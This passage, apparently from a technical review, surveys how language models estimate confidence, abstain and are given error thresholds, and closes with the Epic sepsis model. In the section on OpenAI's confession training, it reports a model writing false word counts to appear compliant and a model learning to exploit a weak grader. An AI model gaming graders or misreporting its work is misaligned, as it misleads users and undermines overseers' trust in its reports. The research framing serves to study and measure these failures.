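The scores turned out to track two different things. One was accuracy, and the other was consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours a single option. For a question with *M* options that the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, Yax and colleagues define consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln M}$$

The numerator is the entropy of the model's answers. Semantic entropy is the same quantity computed over groups of sampled answers. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

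Suppose a question has four options, and the model assigns 95% probability to one wrong option and divides the other 5% evenly among the remaining three. The entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.0167, or 0.253. Dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives 0.18, so consistency is 0.82, even though the model's accuracy on this question is only 1.7%.

| How the model divides its probability | Accuracy | Consistency |
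|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option, the rest spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 95% on one wrong option, the rest spread evenly | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on one wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence score that tracks consistency can't distinguish the first two rows, because it would give the same high confidence to an error the model repeats nearly every time as to a reliably correct answer.

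This happened on the held-out medical topics, where the trained score for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The score was high on many questions where the model nearly always chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, although the model's accuracy on many questions was well below that.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's score correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included harder multiplications as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. The test was therefore much closer to the training data than it was in medicine. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and the academic subjects, the models' scores followed consistency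 more closely than accuracy.

Yax and colleagues confirmed the role of distance by measuring how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest 100 questions in each training set. Scores matched accuracy more closely on questions that were more similar to the training set. The order of learning also supports the role of distance. The models learned to track consistency early in training. With more passes over the medical and academic questions, their scores came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The models seem to have learned which familiar questions they get wrong, but not how to recognise errors on unfamiliar ones.

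The researchers also retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network, because the last layer determines the option probabilities and the original probe might simply have read consistency off it. The scores still tracked consistency, but their average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

On unfamiliar topics, then, the option probabilities already provide much of what this training does. Yax and colleagues suggest that a firmly held false belief may be undetectable from a model's internal signals because it produces the same signal as a true one. This is plausible for plain recall but less convincing for questions that a model can check by working them out, such as the logical formulas on which models corrected most of their errors. The experiment did not allow models to work out their answers.

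### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reward training normally pays only for right answers, which encourages overconfidence. In *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward subtracts a Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define it as

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

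Both parts of the reward are necessary. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| What the model writes | Reward for correctness only | Brier score only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, 100% confidence | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states. With the Brier score alone, the model would get the highest reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and rating it at 0%. Replacing the Brier score with log loss in the combined reward would not be safe, because the honest answer in the first row would then score −0.07, less than the deliberately wrong one.

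Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often lacked information it needed. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. A model with that accuracy would get the same AUROC and ECE by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy (62.1%), with an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03.

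RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, but the reward had more effect on calibration. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE only to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its responses.

#### Changing the target

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, used a different target in a method called CogAlign. They sampled ten answers to each training question and calculated the share that were right, which is the usual target, then adjusted it for how much the wrong answers varied. They rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to the adjusted number.

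If seven of the ten samples are right and the other three give the same wrong answer, the target is 70%. If the three wrong answers all differ, the target rises to 74%, on the theory that the right answer has no strong competitor. If all ten samples are wrong, the target is 25% when they agree and 0% when they all differ. This last adjustment is a poor choice for flagging errors, because it gives a repeated error a higher score than varied ones. Li and colleagues chose it because they want the stated number to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, even a false one.

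CogAlign nevertheless improved the scores of two older models. On the two question sets used for training, it lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.265 to 0.075 and raised its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.642. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.078 and its AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.727. When the training target was just the share of right answers, without the adjustment, the ECEs were 0.102 for Llama and 0.148 for Mistral, so much of the improvement in calibration didn't depend on the adjustment.

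### The effect of the training method

A developer could also restore calibration by returning to the log loss used in pretraining. Xie and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning with log loss on example answers, reinforcement learning with a reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones. They measured token confidence on seven tasks, using the model's yes-or-no judgement of its own answer when the answer was free text.

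| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages support only part of that claim. Both methods slightly lowered calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so any damage from that stage was probably present before the experiment began. The clear result is that supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the starting model's calibration.

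Supervised fine-tuning also made a confidence threshold useful for deciding when to search. The researchers had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below the threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

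The choice of example answers also affects accuracy. Training a model on the solutions supplied with a set of school maths problems lowered its accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

### Learning to abstain without labels

Most of these methods require someone to mark answers right or wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used token confidence instead. They had each of six small models answer 700 short factual questions and ranked its answers by token confidence. They then trained each model to write "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest confidence and to repeat its own answer on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model to abstain on the questions the original had got wrong. The 700 test questions were about different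 people and things from those in the training questions, and a separate language model graded the answers.

| Model | Error rate before training | Trained with labels | Trained on token confidence | Questions still answered | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% | 29 → 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% | 41 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% | 56 → 32 |
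| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% | 24 → 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 34 → 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 42 → 16 |

The error rates cover only the questions that the models answered. The last two columns refer to the version trained on token confidence, and the last column assumes that the untrained models answered every question. Training without labels worked about as well as training with them, but the comparison is imprecise. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 test questions, so even a difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The models also lost many of their right answers, over 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly 80% for Qwen3 4B.

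Training without labels can't fix confident errors, and may strengthen them. A model that gives a wrong answer with high token confidence is then trained to repeat it. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all items. They must have used a much looser threshold for that figure than those in the table, at which wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all questions, but they don't state it.

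### Rewarding a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a separate report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, another model scores the report for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure doesn't lower that reward.

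In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence to appear to have counted the words, but some of the numbers were wrong. In its report, the model said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke failures such as hallucination and ignored instructions. On average, the model failed to comply and didn't report it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it complied. This figure alone doesn't show what share of failures the reports catch, because that depends on how often the model failed. It would have left about 9% of its failures unreported if it failed in half the cases, and 44% if it failed in a tenth of them. The failure rate was probably high, since the tests were meant to provoke failures.

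The researchers also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit this grader, so its answers looked better but became less accurate. Its reports became more honest over the same period, even though their grader was just as easy to fool. OpenAI suggests that a truthful report backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one.

Nearly all the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore more promising for shortcuts and skipped instructions, which the model has information about, than for false facts. For example, a model might usefully confess that it left a required section out of a summary, but it probably would not flag a wrong dose that it would repeat every time. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and planned to train the method at larger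 scale and combine it with monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

### What carries over to new domains

Damani et al. and Li et al. both tested their trained models on kinds of questions not covered in training. The table averages the results over all question sets in each group. It also includes two alternatives that Damani et al. fitted to the answers of the model trained only for correctness: a linear probe, and a second language model trained with log loss to predict whether an answer was right.

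| Method | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, trained on paragraphs | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, trained on maths | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second language model, paragraphs | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe, paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| CogAlign, Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| CogAlign, Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

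The test of whether CogAlign's calibration carries over to new questions was easy, so its seemingly perfect result is limited evidence. Llama's accuracy was 70% on the familiar questions and between 59% and 78% on the four new sets, so stating 70% for every new answer would also have given it an average ECE of about 0.07. The same calculation for Mistral gives 0.06. The improvement in ranking on the new questions is better evidence. Average AUROC there rose from 0.56 to 0.65 for Llama and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Mistral.

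On more varied questions, from school maths to obscure facts, RLCR's ECE rose sharply, but it still did better than a constant forecast. The model trained on paragraphs had a Brier score of 0.21 on the new questions, compared with 0.25 if it had stated 62%, its accuracy in training, for every answer. The second language model scored 0.27 and the probe scored 0.38, both worse than the 0.26 that the equivalent constant forecast would have scored. Other probes have done better than this one on familiar questions, but they too learn from labelled answers and are not guaranteed to work on new topics.

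So the ability to rank answers can carry over to new domains, at least partly, but calibration does not reliably do so. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new domain could repair the calibration, but it could not separate a repeated error from a right answer with the same score. None of these studies shows that training teaches a model to make that distinction on unfamiliar topics. On new domains, the RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

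The other training results provide less evidence about new domains. Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on all seven test tasks. Asaria and colleagues changed the people and things in the questions but not the type of question. OpenAI did use test data unlike the training data, so honest reporting may carry over better than calibration does. However, its tests measured whether the model reported failures to follow instructions, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

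Most of these models are also small. The experiments on rewards, fine-tuning and abstention used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and most of those in the study by Yax and colleagues were of similar size. Larger models have more knowledge to check an answer against and can reason for longer, so the same training might teach them to catch more of their repeated errors. Testing this would require labelled questions on topics far from the training data, including many that the model consistently gets wrong.

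## How much a preset threshold can catch

Selective prediction means using the outputs whose confidence passes a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Its value depends on how many errors pass the threshold.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 5% are wrong. A flag catches 70% of the errors but also marks 10% of the correct outputs. The second column shows the same flag when harder work raises the error rate to 15%.

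| | 5% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors flagged | 350 | 1,050 |
| Right outputs flagged | 950 | 850 |
| Outputs to review | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 450 |
| Outputs used without review | 8,700 | 8,100 |
| Residual error rate | 1.7% | 5.6% |

In the first case, a hospital could promise that fewer than 2% of its unreviewed outputs are wrong. In the second, that promise would be false, even though the flag works exactly as before.

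This flag lets through 30% of errors and 90% of correct outputs, so it divides the odds of an error by three, whatever the starting odds. If 5% of all outputs are wrong, the odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 57, an error rate of 1.7% among the outputs that pass. That rate exceeds the promised 2% once the underlying error rate rises above 5.8%. The share of outputs flagged hardly changes between 5% and 5.8%, so the rise is hard to detect from the size of the review queue.

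### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

That calculation assumed that someone knew how well the flag works. In practice they have to estimate it from labelled cases, and a small sample can mislead. If 100 outputs pass a threshold and none of them is wrong, the true error rate could still be close to 3%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this as follows:

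1. Run the model on a calibration set of labelled cases, and record each output's score and whether the output is wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the outputs that pass and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate of the outputs that pass. At 95% confidence, this is the highest rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, keep the one with the most coverage. If there are none, the target is out of reach with this model, score and calibration set.

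Because labelled cases determine the threshold, the scores only have to rank the outputs well, not be calibrated.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use a very similar procedure under the name conformal risk control. (The method first published under that name makes a slightly different promise. It keeps the error within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for the one at hand.)

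#### How many labelled cases it takes

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* accepted cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Supporting a 1% limit at 95% confidence therefore requires

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which means at least 299 accepted cases without a single error. Each error in the sample raises the requirement.

| Errors among the accepted cases | Cases needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
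|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

Only accepted cases count, so a threshold that accepts half the cases needs about twice as many labels. Salem and colleagues found a similar minimum in practice. With 25 labelled science questions, no threshold could support a 10% limit for Llama 3.1 8B. With 100 questions, they could accept 56% of its answers, and with 500, 70%.

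The table also assumes a single threshold, fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a mistake among the candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 757. Another is to test the thresholds in order, from strictest to most permissive, and stop at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for the first remedy and report using the second, but their printed procedure doesn't stop at the first failure, so their proof does not strictly cover that procedure.

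Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the number they tried. Their method was supposed to exceed the 10% limit in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11%, even when the test and calibration questions came from the same source. The missing correction and chance variation in the test samples are likelier causes than the small calibration set they blame, since a smaller set should make the bound more cautious. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows with an exact counterexample that another published selection rule can miss its target even when the cases don't change.

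#### What the thresholds achieved

Dong and Shinnou tested seven small open models on trivia questions and used semantic entropy over ten samples as the score. They repeated the random split into calibration and test questions 100 times. The coverage figures below are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate without a threshold | 5% limit: splits with no threshold | 5% limit: coverage | 10% limit: coverage |
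|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 57% |

Halving the permitted error rate greatly reduced the share of answers that the weaker models kept. Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5 14B but kept more of its answers at the 5% limit, so its scores must have been better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

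The 95% confidence also covers the splits in which the method finds no threshold. On a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it found a threshold for Vicuna 13B at the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. When a target is barely achievable, the method tends to find a threshold only if the calibration sample is unusually favorable, so a threshold found in such a case deserves less than the stated 95% confidence.

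A strict limit on errors can be out of reach even with thousands of labels. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,850 labelled questions to set thresholds on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence. The questions were mostly about obscure people and things, and the model got 55% of them wrong when it had to answer them all. In the version with the simplest scoring rules, the threshold for a 20% limit let through 20% of the answers, and 13% of those were wrong. No threshold could support a 10% limit, which Zong and colleagues attribute to limited calibration data and the correction for trying 101 thresholds.

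#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over many cases like those in the calibration set, not to any single output. A 2% limit can hold even if 90% of the accepted outputs are routine cases with a 1% error rate and the other 10% are unusual cases with an 11% error rate. A doctor reading the output for one of the unusual cases would be wrong to think the output has a 98% chance of being right.

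The guarantee also relies on the grader to identify errors. Dong and Shinnou marked a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so a wrong answer could pass. Random grading mistakes mainly make the method too cautious. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the calibration labels, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 57%, and the error rate fell too. But if a grader regularly accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, the bound would not account for those errors.

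### Errors with high confidence

A strict threshold can remove most errors only if most errors have low scores. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and questions about financial tables, then repeated each question with changes such as reordered options, new wording or irrelevant extra text. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the answers agreed.

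| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Agreement was clearly informative, since answers below the threshold were nearly six times as likely to be wrong. But flagging them caught only 40% of the errors and reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Requiring perfect agreement would still have let through about 1,170 errors. In 78% of the errors above the threshold, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. (The 23,170 results come from at most 800 different questions, so one stubborn mistake can count many times.)

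Agreement among a model's samples can separate right answers from wrong ones only when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, no wrong answer can get more than half of the samples, so agreement above 50% shows that the answer is right. If the wrong answers are all the same, even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) measured the spread of wrong answers on problems where the models' most common answer was wrong. The median spread was equivalent to 1.33 to 1.5 equally common wrong answers, which would require a threshold of about 67% to 75%, and half of these problems would need a higher one.

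Repeated errors are common in other tests too. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of a set of hard science questions, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), although part of the agreement between runs came from the model's tendency to pick options in certain positions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that 68% of the confident errors in post-trained models recurred identically over ten samples. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model was wrong less often with reasoning, but its wrong answers matched each other more often.

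In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) asked whether a small disturbance is more likely to change a model's confident wrong answers than its confident right ones. GPT-4.1 mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions and got 36% of them wrong. A threshold that flagged answers below 80% confidence would have missed 58% of those errors, because the model had stated at least 80% confidence in them.

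Okutomi then took 40 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered correctly and 40 it had confidently answered wrongly. He ran them through three open models, added small random changes to the numbers representing the input, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. This movement differed between the two groups by at most 0.13 standard deviations in any model, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about a model's own mistakes, because the open models may have known answers that GPT-4.1 mini did not. The finance results are more direct evidence because they measure the tested model's own errors.

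Structured models also make errors that no threshold can catch. If 1,000 patients each have a calibrated readmission risk of 2%, about 20 will return, and the score can't separate them from the other 980. But the hospital knows to expect about 20. A language model's agreement score doesn't provide an expected number of errors until someone has labelled a sample of its answers.

### When the cases, the model or the prompt change

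A guarantee based on old cases depends on new cases being similar. Salem and colleagues calibrated a 10% limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. The researchers had judged difficulty by each model's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% and 36%.

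Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the violations for these two models to 0% in the first version of the test and 2% in the second. A stricter method, designed to protect every group at once, reduced Qwen's coverage on the original mixture from 85% to 48%. Grouping also helps only if someone has identified the relevant groups and labelled enough cases in each.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested larger changes. They used language models that choose from a fixed list of options, and changed the topic, the frequency of each option or the list itself. In one test, they removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. The error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with the best of their scores, and in 5 to 15 with the probability of the chosen option as the score. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes that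 the calibration data don't represent.

Structured models have the same weakness. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five predictors of chronic kidney disease, all well calibrated on their original data, on hospital patients from another database. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance, and their calibration errors rose by about 0.7, so no threshold from the original data would have been useful. This was an extreme test, because the researchers had to fill in seven missing inputs and the share of patients with the disease differed by 39 percentage points between the two datasets.

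Fixed outcomes make it easier to notice changes in how often each option appears. Saeed and colleagues compared each option's frequency in the latest 50 decisions with its earlier frequency. This detected 95% to 99% of these changes, which detectors based on confidence missed. A structured model's predictions allow the same check, but free text has no fixed list of options to count.

#### New models and new prompts

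A threshold can also fail when the system changes, for example when it gets a new prompt. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold fitted with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage was only 36%, compared with 67% under the old threshold. A third prompt, in formal academic language, raised the error rate only to 7.8%. Without labelled cases, no one could have known which of the two changes was harmless.

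Rewording only the question about confidence can move answers across a threshold. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), this moved 4.0% to 9.1% of otherwise identical answers across a threshold of 0.8.

Thresholds don't transfer between models either. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% differed more than threefold between them. The same problem affects language models that grade other models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes first running each new version on a fixed set of labelled examples, then recalibrating or rejecting it if its scores have changed too much.

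Retraining a structured model can also make its old threshold wrong. But the hospital usually decides when to retrain, and the model has no prompt that a colleague could reword. If a language model runs on another company's servers, the hospital may not control when the version changes.

### Scores with few distinct values

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score with 15 distinct values allows at most 15 useful thresholds, however well it ranks outputs. Suppose 60% of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 95%, and 6% of those answers are wrong. A user with a 5% error limit can't accept just the more reliable answers in that group, because they all have the same score. The user can accept only the few answers with higher confidence, if there are any, and has to review the rest.

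This problem affects stated confidence most. When Merdjanovska and colleagues changed the scale to whole numbers from 0 to 9, Qwen3-32B used only seven of the ten values on one dataset, and most of its scores were 8 or 9. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence from three trained models allowed 15 to 22 thresholds on maths problems, while a score computed from a trained model's internal state allowed 372.

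This limit is easier to fix than the others because token probabilities or repeated samples can break the ties. The simplified HOSPITAL score also has this limit, with at most 13 possible totals grouped into three levels of risk. Logistic regression and boosted trees usually produce many more distinct values.

### Long texts and multi-step tasks

Most of these experiments used short answers that are either right or wrong. Zong and colleagues, for example, leave multi-claim answers for future work. Arithmetic gives at least a rough idea of the problem for longer outputs.

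Summaries in the CARE study are about 17 sentences long. If 5% of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, 58% of summaries of that length contain at least one error. If the flag from the start of this section is applied to every sentence and reviewers correct the flagged ones, 23% of summaries still contain an error that the flag missed. Reviewers would also have to check most summaries, because 91% have at least one flagged sentence. These shares would be lower if errors clustered in a few difficult summaries.

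A limit on sentences is therefore much weaker than the same limit on summaries. To support a 2% limit on summaries at 95% confidence, a hospital would need a score for each whole summary and at least 149 accepted summaries in which reviewers found no errors.

In a multi-step task, small errors accumulate in the same way. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. Applying the same flag at each step would reduce the share of tasks with an uncorrected error from 18% to about 6%, but it would also interrupt 89% of the tasks for review.

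Assuming that errors at different steps are independent is unrealistic, and the assumption can be wrong in either direction. If an agent misreads a patient's weight in the second step, it can calculate every later dose correctly from the wrong number, with high confidence at each step. Those later steps also differ from the steps in a calibration set made from error-free tasks. But some mistakes become obvious, for example when a program fails to run. Calibrating on the results of whole tasks avoids guessing how errors combine, but a 1% error limit would require at least 299 accepted tasks without an error.

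A structured model that makes one prediction per case has neither problem, but a model that predicts repeatedly does accumulate errors. If a sepsis predictor had a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour, and the hours were independent, 21% of healthy patients would set off at least one alarm in a day.

### Telling the model the penalty

Someone has to apply a structured model's threshold from outside the model. With a language model, a user can also state in the prompt how serious a mistake would be, and the model can answer or decline accordingly. This would be convenient if it worked, because it requires no labelled cases or access to the model's internals.

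Zong and colleagues wrote a prompt, I-CALM, that has the model state its confidence, lists the points for each outcome, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. They compared the prompt with a threshold applied to stated confidence outside the prompt, set so that each model answered the same share of the questions.

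| Model | Questions answered | Error rate, outside threshold | Error rate, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The outside threshold did better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini and worse for Llama, and the difference for Gemini was within the margin of error. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7%, which is the average of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, the weakest of the three models.

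The models also didn't weigh the points at stake when deciding whether to answer. With a version of the prompt that left out the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but it still answered about 69% of the questions, the same share as before. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, it should never have answered, but it answered about 43% of the questions.

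Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of small open models. The prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the threshold.

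Models' poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, gave them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not reliably. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

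One advantage of an outside threshold is that raising it can never increase the number of answers. In Moon's tests, one fitted to the models' self-checks, using labels from the same questions, clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. One fitted on trivia questions and applied to questions about obscure facts did worse than that line at 75%.

Training can teach a model to abstain more sensibly. The table compares the approaches that Terven and colleagues tried with Qwen3-14B, including the trained judge described earlier. The results are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 trivia questions.

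| Method | Questions answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the threshold in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Same, after the best reinforcement learning run type | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Outside threshold on the model's recalibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Outside threshold on a trained judge's recalibrated score | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning changed the untrained model's behaviour a lot, but the three runs of each type varied too much to show which training choices helped. One difficulty is that the training compares the rewards of several replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers their rewards equally, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The model therefore learns about the threshold only when some replies abstain and others don't.

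Nearly all of the trained judge's extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, 85%. The self-check passed only two of the 2,000 answers at that threshold, while the judge passed 21%, and 11% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, which the judge had not trained on, 34% of the answers that passed at 85% were wrong, more than twice the 15% the threshold was meant to allow.

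## What happens in deployed systems

Staff act on a deployed model's outputs before the correct answers are known, if they ever are. An error rate from such a model therefore means little unless the reader knows who did the counting and whether they counted patients, alerts, notes or members of staff.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a logistic regression that gives hospital patients a sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by University of Michigan researchers, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis.

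At an alert threshold score of 6, the model alerted on 18% of the stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Alerting on the same number of patients at random would have caught 18%. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients the model caught. The other 183 had not received them in time, and the model alerted on about 38 patients for each of them.

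The gap between the two sets of results came partly from different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a similar gap for Epic's other models, whose AUROCs were lower and more variable in outside studies than in Epic's own reports.

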